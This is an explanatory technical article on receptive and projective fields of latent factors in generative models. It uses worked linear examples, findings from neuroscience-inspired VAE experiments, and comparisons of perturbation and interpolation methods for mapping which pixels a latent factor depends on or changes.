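# Measuring which input regions a latent factor in a generative model depends on

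## What are the receptive field and the projective field of a latent factor?

A generative model learns the distribution of a dataset, such as photographs of faces, closely enough to produce new examples that could have belonged to it. Nearly all such models are now neural networks, and most of them use latent factors, which are internal variables whose values control what the picture looks like. Training determines what each factor does, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

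For example, *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) describes a version of StyleGAN2, a face generator, that produces pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. It starts each new face from 512 new random numbers. A small network turns these into a second list of numbers, and further learned transformations turn that list into 4,928 "style" values, which adjust the picture at successive layers as the generator builds it up from a coarse grid to full resolution. Any of the three lists can serve as the set of latent factors. Researchers also treat a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many latent values that move together, as a factor, because a property such as head pose may lie along one.

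A latent factor's receptive field is the set of pixels the model uses to infer the factor's value from a given picture. Its projective field is the set of pixels that change when someone changes that value.

### Which models have an encoder

A latent factor has a receptive field only if the model has an encoder, the part that computes latent values from data. Every model described here has a decoder, which produces data from latent values, but some have no encoder.

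A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder takes an image and returns a mean and a variance for each latent factor, which define a distribution over its values. The decoder reconstructs the image from values drawn from these distributions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that are far from a simple standard one, usually a bell curve. Because the encoder returns a distribution rather than a single number, a factor's "inferred value" has to be defined by convention, usually as the mean.

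Generative adversarial networks (GANs), such as StyleGAN2, have a decoder, called the generator, but no encoder. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The discriminator takes images as input, but it outputs a realism score rather than latent values. Finding the latents for a given photograph therefore requires either a search or training an extra network. Receptive fields measured with an extra network are properties of that network as much as of the GAN.

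A normalizing flow avoids this problem by using a single reversible network. The network maps latents to an image, x = G(z), and its inverse maps an image back to the exact latents that produce it. However, a flow needs as many latent values as the image has pixel values. In *RG-Flow*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2020) contrast this exact inversion with the approximate inference of VAEs and other models that rely on a separate inference network. They trained their flow on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and found latents for broad properties such as gender and emotion, as well as for details such as the shape of a single eye.

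To build a latent diffusion model, developers first train a VAE to compress images, then freeze it and train a diffusion model in its latent space, as *MAGiDiff* (2026) describes. The diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a plausible latent code in many small steps, and the VAE's decoder turns the finished code into pixels. FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, has this structure. According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), its autoencoder has 16 latent channels, compared with 4 in the original latent diffusion design. Its developers trained it with flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise towards a clean code, as *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) explains.

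A latent diffusion model has an encoder but doesn't use it to generate a picture from text alone. Two sets of its variables could count as latent, the starting noise and the finished code. Anyone who reports a field for such a model has to specify which set they mean, because the entire diffusion network lies between the two.

### Two terms from neuroscience

Charles Sherrington used "receptive field" in 1906 for the area of a dog's skin from which he could trigger a scratch reflex. In 1938 Keffer Hartline applied the term to single neurons in the frog's retina. It now means the portion of sensory space in which a stimulus changes a neuron's response.

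Lehky and Sejnowski introduced the projective field in *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988), fifty years after Hartline. They trained a neural network to compute the curvature of simple surfaces from shaded images. Its units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of real neurons in the visual cortex, which physiologists commonly took for detectors of edges or bars. Nobody had associated such receptive fields with shading before, so an observer who had only the receptive fields would probably have guessed the wrong function. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one should also consider a neuron's connections to neurons at later stages of processing, which they called its projective field.

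In *The projective field of retinal bipolar cells*, Asari and Meister stimulated single bipolar cells in the salamander retina while recording from a population of ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output. A single bipolar cell's signal reached many types of ganglion cell, over a surprisingly large distance and through chains of several synapses. Their definition of the projective field therefore includes every downstream cell that a neuron's signal reaches, even if only through other cells. This broader definition is the useful one for generative models, because many network layers usually separate a latent factor from the image.

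### The definitions for latent factors

The encoder is f, the decoder is g, x is an image and z is a set of latent values. The encoder infers the value fₖ(x) for factor k, and the decoder gives the value gᵢ(z) to pixel i.

- The **receptive field** of factor k is the set of pixels on which fₖ depends. Pixel i belongs to it if there are two images that differ only at pixel i and for which fₖ returns different values.
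- The **projective field** of factor k is the set of pixels that vary with zₖ. Pixel i belongs to it if there are two latent codes that differ only in zₖ and for which gᵢ returns different values.

If a factor is a direction rather than a single variable, the same definitions apply, but a step along the direction replaces the change in zₖ, and the component of f(x) along the direction replaces fₖ.

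Both definitions cover every possible image or code, which no experiment can do. In practice, a researcher starts from one image or code and gets a map that holds there. *3D-Var Data Assimilation using a Variational Autoencoder* (2023) computes such maps for a VAE trained on weather data by adding 1 to one latent value, decoding, and subtracting the original output. Subtracting 1 from the latent value instead gives a map that is not the exact negative of the first. Adding 1 also gives a different map when the starting state of the atmosphere is different. The paper attributes both effects to the decoder's nonlinearity, and the second also to seasonal rescaling of the data. A published projective field is therefore either an example from one starting code or an average over several, and knowing which helps in interpreting it.

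For very small changes, both fields can be described with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how much each output of a network changes per small change in each input. Column k of the decoder's Jacobian, ∂gᵢ/∂zₖ, is a local projective field of factor k. Row k of the encoder's Jacobian, ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ, is a local receptive field. These versions grade pixels by strength instead of classing them as inside or outside the field. A zero does not prove that a pixel lies outside the field, because a derivative can be zero at one image and nonzero at another.

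Here, the "input region" of a latent factor means a region of the data space, such as a patch of the picture or, for the weather model, a piece of the map. This holds whether the picture is going into an encoder or coming out of a decoder, so both fields lie on the same grid of pixels and can be overlaid and compared. The term can be confusing for a decoder, whose own input is the latent code. For convolutional networks, a decoder's "receptive field" ordinarily means something different, the patch of latent code that can affect one output pixel. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025), a paper on editing images inside the latent space of a diffusion model, lists this quantity alongside others.

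### Other names for the same maps

Researchers have not agreed on these terms. Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, use both in the sense defined above. They built a VAE as a model of early vision and measured both fields for the same latents. They measured the receptive fields by feeding noise images to the encoder, and the projective fields by moving one latent and comparing the decoder's outputs. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to planning*, likewise use "projective field" for the changes in a predicted image caused by changing a latent state, and describe it as the complement of the receptive field. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses the term "latent receptive fields" on the encoder's side. From here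 on, "receptive field" refers to inference from pixels and "projective field" to the generation of pixels.

Terminology varies across papers. Hu and colleagues use "receptive field" for the average response of the generated image to a small change in a latent, which is a projective field. He and colleagues coin "generative field" for the decoder's side, and Csikor and colleagues sometimes use the same phrase. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* calls the decoder's side the "influence field" and uses "receptive field" in its usual sense for the encoder.

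An older confusion is between a latent's receptive field and its basis image, the fixed picture that the latent adds to the output in some simple models. It arises because basis images learned from natural scenes look very much like the receptive fields of neurons in the visual cortex. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* warns against calling basis images receptive fields, because they are internal connections of the model and not characteristics of its responses. The researchers estimated the receptive fields separately, from how the units responded to input.

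When a paper's terms are unclear, the most reliable way to tell which field the researchers measured is to check what they varied. If they changed a latent and recorded the pixels, they measured a projective field, even if they called it something else.

### What the wiring allows and what the network does

The papers also differ in whether they measured anything. He et al. calculate the size of a generative field from the layers' kernel sizes (how many neighbouring values each layer combines) and strides (how far it steps each time). For StyleGAN2, the formula gives a square 251 pixels wide for an early layer and one 11 pixels wide for a late layer. The calculation doesn't require running the network, and an untrained StyleGAN2 would have the same figures.

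A unit's architectural field is the largest region that the network's wiring allows to affect the unit or be affected by it. Its effective field is the part of that region where the trained network shows a measurable effect, and it can be much smaller. In a fully connected network, every unit is linked to every pixel, so the architectural field is the whole image and carries no information about any particular factor.

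The two can differ greatly even when every connection has the same strength. In a network with ten layers above a single row of pixels, where each layer adds up pairs of neighbouring values from the layer below, a unit at the top can receive input from 11 pixels. Its architectural field is therefore 11 pixels wide. Because every weight is one, a pixel's influence on that unit equals the number of paths between them, which is 1 for the pixel at either end and 252 for the pixel in the middle. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) solve this case for any number of layers. The path counts follow the binomial coefficients, so the pattern of influence approaches a bell curve as the stack gets deeper.

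In their experiments, Luo and colleagues count a pixel as part of the effective field if its influence exceeds about 4.5% of the central pixel's, so the effective field in the ten-layer example is 7 pixels wide. With forty layers, the architectural field grows to 41 pixels but the effective field only to 15. In general, the architectural field grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the effective field in proportion to the square root of that number. If the stack is turned upside down, so that one latent at the top feeds the pixels below, the same path counts describe a projective field.

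Real networks have unequal weights, and training changes them. Luo and colleagues report that the effective field of some deep networks starts small and grows during training. Researchers cannot predict its final size by arithmetic on the layers, so they have to measure it, and the size they report depends on the cutoff they choose.

Researchers also use the word "effective" in different senses. In *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, Le and Borji (2017) define the effective receptive field as the area of the image that can influence a neuron, and they calculate it from filter sizes and strides. Luo and colleagues (2017) call this architectural field the theoretical receptive field.

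## Can a factor depend on pixels that it does not generate?

A factor can depend on pixels that it does not generate. When two factors both contribute to a pixel, inferring one of them requires deciding how much of that pixel's value comes from the other. Any pixel that affects this decision also affects the estimate, even if the factor being inferred can never change that pixel. A model with three pixels is enough to show this and can be solved by hand.

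### A model with three pixels

Suppose an image is a row of three pixels generated from two latent factors. Factor 1 adds its value to pixels 1 and 2, factor 2 adds its value to pixels 2 and 3, and each pixel also receives random noise with variance 1. In matrix form, x = Wz + noise, where x is the image, z holds the two factor values, and the columns of W are w₁ = (1, 1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1). The factors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

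The projective fields are the columns of W. Raising factor 1 by one unit brightens pixels 1 and 2 by one unit each and does not change pixel 3. *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (2018) calls these columns "projective fields" in a linear model of how the visual cortex interprets images.

Inference runs the other way. Combining the image with what the model assumes about the factors in advance (the prior) gives a distribution over factor values called the posterior, and its mean serves as the estimate. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, give the formula for models of this kind. For an average image of zero, it is

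ẑ = (WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹Wᵀx

where σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. They also show that a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder arrives at this formula when training finds the best solution.

The formula has two steps. The product Wᵀx gives each factor a score for how well the image matches its projective field: x₁ + x₂ for factor 1 and x₂ + x₃ for factor 2. If inference stopped there, the receptive and projective fields would be identical. But both scores include pixel 2, so the inverse matrix has to correct for counting it twice. Here WᵀW + I has 3s on the diagonal and 1s off it, and its inverse has ⅜ on the diagonal and −⅛ off it. The estimate for factor 1 is therefore

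ẑ₁ = ⅜(x₁ + x₂) − ⅛(x₂ + x₃) = 0.375x₁ + 0.25x₂ − 0.125x₃

These weights define factor 1's receptive field and measure how strongly the factor's inferred value depends on each pixel. Pixel 3 is in the receptive field, so masking it can change the inferred value of factor 1, even though changing factor 1 never changes pixel 3.

### Why the weight on pixel 3 is negative

Suppose that only pixel 2 is bright, so the image is (0, 1, 0). Either factor could be responsible, and the formula gives both an estimate of 0.25. If pixel 3 is also bright, the estimate for factor 2 rises to 0.625, because only factor 2 reaches pixel 3. Factor 2 then accounts for much of the brightness in pixel 2 too, so the estimate for factor 1 falls to 0.125, even though pixels 1 and 2 have not changed. In this effect, called explaining away, evidence for one cause lowers the inferred value of another cause of the same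 data.

The formula can also be written as ẑ₁ = (x₁ + x₂ − ẑ₂)/3, which does not include pixel 3 directly. Factor 1's estimate depends on its own two pixels, minus what factor 2 already accounts for, and pixel 3 affects it only by helping to determine factor 2's estimate. If factor 2 were fixed at a known value, factor 1's estimate would no longer depend on pixel 3.

Pixel 3 is a suppressor variable, which improves an estimate without being informative on its own. Across images from this model, pixel 3 has zero correlation with factor 1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which one channel carries a signal plus a disturbance and a second carries only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the channels get weights of 1 and −1. Someone who read these weights as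 importance would conclude that both channels contain the signal equally. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. A model may still need age to interpret a blood pressure reading, because the baseline shifts with age.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a rule, due to Haufe and colleagues, that recovers the projective field from the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the data. In the three-pixel model, pixel 3 has variance 2 and a covariance of 1 with pixel 2, so its entry becomes 0.25 × 1 − 0.125 × 2 = 0. The other two entries are both 1, so the result is exactly the projective field, (1, 1, 0).

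The same encoder can give different maps for a factor, depending on the test images. If a researcher feeds the encoder white noise, in which all pixels are independent, and correlates each pixel with the inferred value of factor 1, the correlations recover the inference weights. If the researcher uses images generated by the model instead, the same procedure gives the projective field.

### When the two fields coincide

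If factor 2 generated only pixel 3, the two factors would share no pixels, and the weights for factor 1 would be (⅓, ⅓, 0), which is its projective field divided by three. The general condition for weights to be proportional to projective fields is that the columns of W are orthogonal, meaning that the entry-by-entry products of any two columns sum to zero. Columns that share no pixels always meet this condition. Overlapping columns can also meet it if the products cancel, as they do for (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0).

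Increasing the noise also makes the receptive field more like the projective field, which does not change. With noise variance σ², the weight on pixel 3 divided by the weight on pixel 1 is −1/(2 + σ²). This ratio is nearly −½ for an almost noiseless image, −⅓ in the example above, and −1/12 when the variance is 10. So even in a linear model, the shape of a receptive field depends partly on the assumed noise variance.

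Training can remove the mismatch. Lucas and colleagues prove that a linear VAE's decoder has orthogonal columns at its best solution. A standard VAE's encoder treats the factors as independent given the image, which in the linear case is true only if the columns are orthogonal. Rotating the columns towards orthogonality therefore improves the training objective without worsening the model's fit to the data. A linear VAE trained on three-pixel images would replace the two overlapping factors with orthogonal mixtures of them. Lucas and colleagues also cite Rolinek and colleagues, who found a similar pressure towards orthogonality in deep VAEs by approximating them as linear.

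The factors can be rotated without changing the fit only because the bell-curve prior is the same in every direction. Many models of natural images instead use a sparse prior, under which most factors stay close to zero for any one image. With a sparse prior, rotating the factors makes the fit worse, so overlapping factors can remain after training.

### Competition among many factors

*Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) studied a model that describes each image patch as a sum of as few stored patterns as possible. When a bar in the image was lengthened, some units' responses grew while the bar fitted the unit's pattern, then fell as it extended further, because other units described the longer bar better. Neurons in the visual cortex show the same effect, called end-stopping. Enlarging a patch of stripes also suppressed some units,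 though many showed little suppression. At low contrast, the competing units respond more weakly, and the patch size that produced the strongest response was on average about 1.16 times as large as at high contrast. The region over which a unit responds therefore depends on the contrast of the test image.

In the three-pixel model, pixel 3 has the same weight whatever the other pixels contain, but in sparse coding a pixel's influence can depend on the others. A single dot well outside a unit's pattern does not activate the unit, and Zhu and Rozell report that mapping with isolated dots supported treating the stored patterns as the units' receptive fields. The distant pixels affect the unit only when there is something inside its pattern that the units compete to represent. Those pixels still belong to the receptive field as defined here, but testing one spot at a time on a blank background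 will miss them.

Factors can compete even in a model without an encoder. *Alternating Back-Propagation for Generator Network* (2016) infers a generator's latent values by adjusting them with gradient steps so that they explain a given example. The paper describes this search as explaining away, with the latent factors competing to explain each example. For the same reason, latent values recovered from a GAN by search can depend on pixels outside their projective fields.

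Competition can also make a factor insensitive to a pixel it can generate. *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding* (Shelton, Sheikh and colleagues, 2015) models each pixel as the largest of the contributions from overlapping components, rather than their sum, to roughly imitate one object hiding another. When one component dominates a pixel, small changes in a weaker component have no effect there, and the pixel's value shows only that the weaker contribution is below the dominant one.

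A factor that covers the whole image creates a much longer-range dependence. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* adds one latent that multiplies the decoder's entire output and comes to track the contrast of the image. If the rest of the image suggests a high overall scale, a local factor needs a smaller value to produce the same local pattern. The trained encoder showed signs of divisive normalisation, a computation common in biological neural networks in which each unit's response is divided by the pooled activity of many units.

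### Fields in a VAE trained on natural images

Csikor and colleagues built a hierarchical VAE with two levels of latent factors as a model of early vision. The first level has a sparse prior and produces the image through a linear decoder, like a much larger version of the three-pixel model. The second level sets the first level's prior through a nonlinear network, so it affects the pixels only by changing which first-level values are likely. During inference, the encoder estimates the second level from the image, then the first level from both the image and the second-level values. All of the model's networks are fully connected, so the architecture does not limit any field.

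Csikor and colleagues estimated each unit's receptive field by averaging 128,000 white-noise images, weighted by the unit's response. The first-level receptive fields were small, striped patches, and the projective fields of the same units looked very similar. The researchers calculated each unit's position and stripe width from the projective fields because these were less noisy.

Whitening the training patches probably contributed to this agreement. It gave the data equal variance in every direction that remained, and the trained model used 1,256 first-level units for data with 1,256 dimensions. If the units vary by similar amounts, a linear model can reproduce such data only if its columns are nearly orthogonal, which is also the condition under which the two fields coincide. The result does not imply that a projective field can replace a receptive field in other models.

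The second-level units had no noticeable linear receptive field. Averaging noise images can only find pixels that consistently raise or lower the response. If a unit responds equally to a stripe and to its negative, the two cancel and the average is blank. Csikor and colleagues therefore also looked for combinations of pixels that affected the response together, and found second-order fields selective for orientation and stripe width. This analysis needed 100 million noise images to show visible structure. The units do depend on the pixels, and a linear classifier could use them to identify an image's texture from 15 options with 88% accuracy, compared with 19% using the first level.

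### The illusory-contour experiment

Csikor and colleagues then tested whether a first-level unit would respond to an edge that was not in the image. They used the Kanizsa square, four discs that are each missing a quarter, placed so that the cut-outs form the corners of a square. People see the square's edges continue across the blank gaps between the discs. For this experiment the researchers trained a version of the model on larger patches, 50 pixels wide, and selected 57 units with compact fields near the centre.

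For each unit, they lined up one illusory edge with the unit's field and moved the figure across it in steps of an eighth of a pixel. They compared the responses with those to a real square and to the same discs rotated so that no square appeared. They used each figure both upright and upside down, which gave 114 cases. At the position where the real square produced its peak response, the illusory square produced on average 70% of that response, and the rotated discs 23%.

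Parts of the discs could fall inside a unit's field, so those ratios alone do not prove that distant pixels matter. The researchers therefore calculated the response each unit's linear field would produce by itself and subtracted it. They also kept only units whose fields barely overlapped the discs (an overlap below 0.1 on their measure) and whose response curves had regular peaks. All nine remaining units responded more strongly to the illusory square than their linear fields predicted. For the rotated discs, the average excess was 0.0065, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

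To find the route by which the discs affected these units, Csikor and colleagues interfered with the second level and ran the same test on two other models:

| Model or intervention | Units | Mean excess response to the illusory square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full two-level model | 9 | 0.076 |
| Second level clamped to zero | 9 | 0.014 |
| Second level drawn from its prior, ignoring the image | 9 | −0.068 (not significant) |
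| VAE with no second level | 29 | 0.011 |
| CORnet, a feed-forward object-recognition network | 40 | −0.0003 (not significant) |

Clamping the second level to zero removed about four fifths of the effect. The first-level units still received the same image through the same feed-forward path, so most of the excess must have depended on the second-level values. In the full model, the discs change those values, which makes an edge in the gap more probable. The unit's estimate therefore rises, even though its own linear field contains almost nothing to support the increase. The remainder is close to the excess in the VAE with no second level, so it probably comes from nonlinear inference within the first level.

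Nine units is a small sample, and the researchers chose their selection criteria to isolate units with a clear effect. No units in the standard 40-pixel model met these criteria. The row in which the second level ignores the image is also weak evidence by itself, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.15.

Csikor and colleagues ran a second experiment on all 57 units, not just the nine selected ones. They placed the same short bar at the centre of each unit's field in both conditions. The surrounding bars either had random orientations or included neighbours that continued the central bar. Aligned neighbours raised the response relative to random ones by 0.36 more than the linear fields predicted. When the second level ignored the image, the difference was −0.08 and not significant.

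### Why distant pixels can raise a factor as well as lower it

Brightening pixel 3 lowers the estimate for factor 1 in the three-pixel model, whereas distant pixels raise a factor's estimate in the illusory-contour experiment. The effects differ because the priors differ. In the three-pixel model, the two factors are independent under the prior and become dependent only when a pixel they both generate is observed. In a model with a second level, the prior can make first-level factors tend to occur together.

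Adding a parent factor to the three-pixel model reproduces this. Suppose the parent pushes factors 1 and 2 in the same direction, giving them a prior correlation of 0.8. Each factor's variance stays at 1 and W is unchanged, so factor 1 still generates only pixels 1 and 2. Its inference weights change from (0.375, 0.25, −0.125) to about (0.224, 0.281, 0.057). A brighter pixel 3 is still evidence for factor 2, but it is now also evidence for the parent, which makes a high value of factor 1 more likely.

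Clamping the parent to zero removes that route and leaves only the competition for pixel 2. The weights become about (0.146, 0.125, −0.021). The two influences cancel if the correlation between the factors is about 0.62. The weight on pixel 3 is then zero, and factor 1's receptive field covers the same two pixels as its projective field even though the factors overlap.

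## How do you map the pixels that a factor changes?

To map a projective field, a researcher decodes a latent code twice, with one factor changed the second time, and compares the two pictures. The procedure is:

1. Choose a starting code, either by drawing one at random from the prior or by encoding a real image.
2. Change one factor and leave the others alone.
3. Decode both codes.
4. Subtract one picture from the other, pixel by pixel.
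5. Take the size of each difference, so that brightening and darkening both count as change.
6. Repeat from many starting codes and average the maps.

Some decoders also take random noise as input. The noise has to be the same in both runs, or the map will include changes that the factor did not cause. *Efficient Flow Matching using Latent Variables* (2025), for example, holds the starting noise fixed while varying one latent coordinate at a time.

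*Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) applies most of this procedure to the VAE of Wan2.1, a video generator. The researchers encoded 1,000 real clips and added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to one latent frame, which typically covers four frames of video. They then decoded the altered and unaltered codes and calculated the root-mean-square pixel difference in each video frame. The effect lasted to the end of the clip, whichever latent frame they changed.

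This is the projective field of a whole latent frame over time, rather than of a single latent over the picture. The perturbation was also large. If latent values normally have a variance near 1, almost none fall outside the range from −3 to 3, but noise this strong puts about a third of them there. A smaller perturbation might have a much weaker effect.

### Four ways to change a factor

Researchers differ most over how far to move the factor, and four choices are common. In the formulas, gᵢ(z) is again the value the decoder gives to pixel i, and eₖ is a code with 1 for factor k and 0 everywhere else.

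- The Jacobian column uses an infinitely small change: Jᵢₖ(z) = ∂gᵢ/∂zₖ.
- A finite step uses a change of fixed size δ: |gᵢ(z + δeₖ) − gᵢ(z)|.
- A sweep, usually called a latent traversal, moves zₖ through a whole range. The map can then show the largest value of gᵢ minus the smallest.
- Replacement swaps in the value z′ₖ from another sample: |gᵢ(z with z′ₖ in place of zₖ) − gᵢ(z)|.

*Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014) shows early pictures of Jacobian columns for a model of handwritten digits with two latent variables. The columns locally matched the changes in writing style that appeared when the researchers varied the latents over a wider range.

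Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*, approximated each column of the decoder's Jacobian by changing one latent very slightly and dividing the change in the picture by the size of the step. This requires one extra decoding per latent. They trained VAEs on 16 by 16 pixel patches of natural photographs and displayed the columns as images. In an ordinary β-VAE, which has an adjustable penalty on its latent distributions, the columns spread across the patch. Adding a training penalty on the absolute size of the Jacobian's entries made the effects more localised.

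Two other summaries of the Jacobian are easy to confuse with a projective field. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) shows heat maps in which each pixel's value combines its derivatives with respect to all the latents, so they show where the image is sensitive but not which factor it is sensitive to. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) adds up the squared derivatives in one column, which measures how strongly a latent affects the image but doesn't show which pixels it changes.

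Increasing a factor can give a different map from decreasing it, as it did for the weather model. *ExploreNet* (2026) uses both directions: it adds a noise pattern to one of an image generator's 16 latent channels at each of 25 denoising steps, repeats the run with the pattern's sign reversed, and averages the two changes in the picture's colour values.

Replacing a factor's value with its value from another sample avoids having to choose a step size. Influence maps use this method and average the absolute pixel change over many swaps. If a factor has a few discrete states instead of a continuous range, the equivalent is to switch it from one state to another.

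### Why the four versions disagree

The table compares them on four decoders that each output one pixel. Every latent follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope, step and sweep start from a code of all zeros, and the two averages are over random starting codes.

| Pixel value | Slope at 0 | Step from 0 to 2 | Sweep from −3 to 3 | Average absolute slope | Average change on replacement |
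| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1.13 |
| max(0, z − 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| z² | 0 | 4 | 9 | 1.60 | 1.27 |
| z₁z₂, changing only z₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The five columns give different maps because the pixels depend nonlinearly on z. If every pixel were a fixed multiple of z, the maps would differ only in overall strength.

A pixel with value max(0, z − 1) stays at zero until z passes 1, so its slope at z = 0 is 0 and the Jacobian column leaves it out. Yet a step to z = 2 changes the pixel by 1, while a step to z = −2 doesn't change it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the same problem for methods that explain a network's output, since an input can contribute to the output even where the gradient is zero. It measures the difference from a reference input instead of the slope, but somebody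 has to choose that reference.

Trained decoders can have thresholds like this. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) describes a model of gerbil calls in which moving parallel to a sparsely populated region of the latent space hardly changed the output, but crossing the region's edge changed it abruptly. A small step would show almost no effect on either side of that edge and a very large effect at the edge.

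If a pixel's value is z², its slope is 2z, which is negative for half of the starting codes and positive for the other half. The signed slopes average to 0, while their absolute values average to about 1.6. Anyone who averaged the signed slopes would conclude that the factor doesn't affect this pixel. A finite step can also miss the effect, because moving z from −1 to 1 leaves z² unchanged.

If a pixel's value is z₁z₂, its slope with respect to z₁ is z₂. When z₂ is 0, changing z₁ by any amount leaves the pixel unchanged, so you can detect the dependence only by starting from codes where z₂ is not 0.

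If you square the change on replacement instead of taking its absolute value, half the average squared change is the variance that factor k produces in the pixel while the other factors stay fixed, averaged over their values. For a pixel equal to z₁z₂, this is 1 for each factor, and the pixel's total variance is also 1. The two values add up to more than the total because the variance comes from both factors acting together and is counted once for each.

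Interactions of this kind also occur in trained models. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate images guided by latents that describe neural activity. In one group of latents, the same change had a consistent meaning across different kinds of object. In another, a change that altered a face's gaze or features had no consistent effect across other kinds of object. Rhodes and Lee also warn that a latent may correspond to different properties of the data in different regions of latent space. Averaging over starting codes would merge these different effects into a single map.

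### Why averaging blurs a moving object

Suppose a bright bar four pixels wide lies on a dark row of 100 pixels whose ends join to form a ring, and one factor sets the bar's position. Moving the bar one pixel to the right darkens the pixel at its left edge and brightens the one just beyond its right edge. The other 98 pixels stay the same, including the three that the bar covers before and after the move. The map from one starting code therefore shows only the bar's two edges.

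If all starting positions are equally likely, each pixel changes in 2% of the runs, so the average map is a uniform 0.02 around the ring. A factor that brightened all 100 pixels by 0.02 without moving anything would have the same average map. With signed differences, the moving factor's map would average to zero, since each pixel brightens as often as it darkens.

The two factors are easy to tell apart in the individual maps because the moving factor changes 2 pixels per run and the other changes 100. A researcher who wants a single picture can publish the spread across starting codes alongside the average. In this example, the standard deviation at each pixel is 0.14 for the moving factor and 0 for the other.

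You can also align the maps with the object before combining them. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) does something similar for StyleGAN. For each generated image, it computes a map of the gradient with respect to each style value, at a reduced resolution of 32 by 32, and a separate network labels regions such as the mouth or the hair. The method then searches for style values whose maps overlap the same kind of region across many images, so it can find a style value that acts on the mouth even when the mouth's position varies.

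### Codes outside the usual range

A large step or a wide sweep can take a latent to values that were rare or absent in training. In *From Points to Spheres* (2025), adding small offsets to the first eight of a simple autoencoder's 128 latents barely changed the output, but as the offsets grew towards 15, the images degraded and some turned completely black. A difference map made from a black image would mark every bright pixel in the original as part of the projective field, even though those differences come from the decoder breaking down rather than from what the factor controls.

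Less extreme values cause milder problems. In latent diffusion models, developers usually scale the latent code so that most values lie between −3 and 3. According to *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), decoding values outside this range produces oversaturated and overexposed images. Both faults can affect areas unrelated to the factor.

The range from −3 to 3 is too wide for some latents. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) reports VAEs in which some latents had a standard deviation far below 1. If a latent's standard deviation were 0.1, a sweep to 3 would end 30 standard deviations from its mean. The paper instead sets each latent's range by multiplying its minimum and maximum across 128 images by 1.5. The best range also need not be symmetric. *Tutorial 8* in the documentation for MMGeneration, a toolkit of generative models, recommends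 a range such as −3 to 8 for moving along a direction in StyleGAN-type models.

Replacing a latent's value with one from a real or generated sample avoids extreme values of that latent, but it can still produce unusual combinations of values if the latents tend to vary together.

### Interpolation between two whole codes

Many papers show a row of pictures in which one face gradually turns into another. Researchers make the row by decoding points between two codes, a and b, often on the straight line (1 − t)a + tb as t goes from 0 to 1. Unlike sweeping one factor, this changes every latent when the two codes are drawn independently, so the changes along the row are the joint effect of all the factors.

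If you change several factors at once, you cannot divide the joint effect among them afterwards. If a pixel's value is z₁z₂, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes it by 1, but changing either factor alone from (0, 0) does nothing. If the value is z₁ − z₂, the same move changes nothing, because z₁ raises it by 1 and z₂ lowers it by 1. Image editors sometimes blend two codes only inside a masked area, which also mixes many factors.

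A straight line between two codes also passes through untypical codes. The length of a code is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For a code of 512 independent normal values with mean 0 and variance 1, the squares add up to about 512, so the length is about √512 ≈ 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. At the midpoint of two such codes, each value is the average of two independent draws and has variance ½, so the length is about √256 = 16. This is more than nine standard deviations below the length of the codes the decoder usually receives.

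White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, gives the same calculation for 100 dimensions, where the length falls from about 10 to 7. His remedy is spherical interpolation, which replaces the straight line with an arc:

slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ] a + [sin(tθ)/sin θ] b

θ is the angle between the two codes. Independent codes with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so both weights at the midpoint are about 0.71 instead of 0.5. This keeps the length of the interpolated code near 22.6.

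Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) compared straight-line and spherical interpolation in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*. They found the latent codes of images from 50 categories in the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, then interpolated between pairs from the same category. A classifier recognised the right category in 3.92% of the images from straight-line interpolation and 64.6% of those from spherical interpolation.

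Bodin and colleagues reached 67.4% with a different correction. For latents with mean zero, they divide any weighted sum of codes by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. At the midpoint both weights are ½, so the divisor is √½, which brings the length from 16 back to 22.6. The formula works for any number of codes, whereas spherical interpolation is defined for two and needs an iterative method for more.

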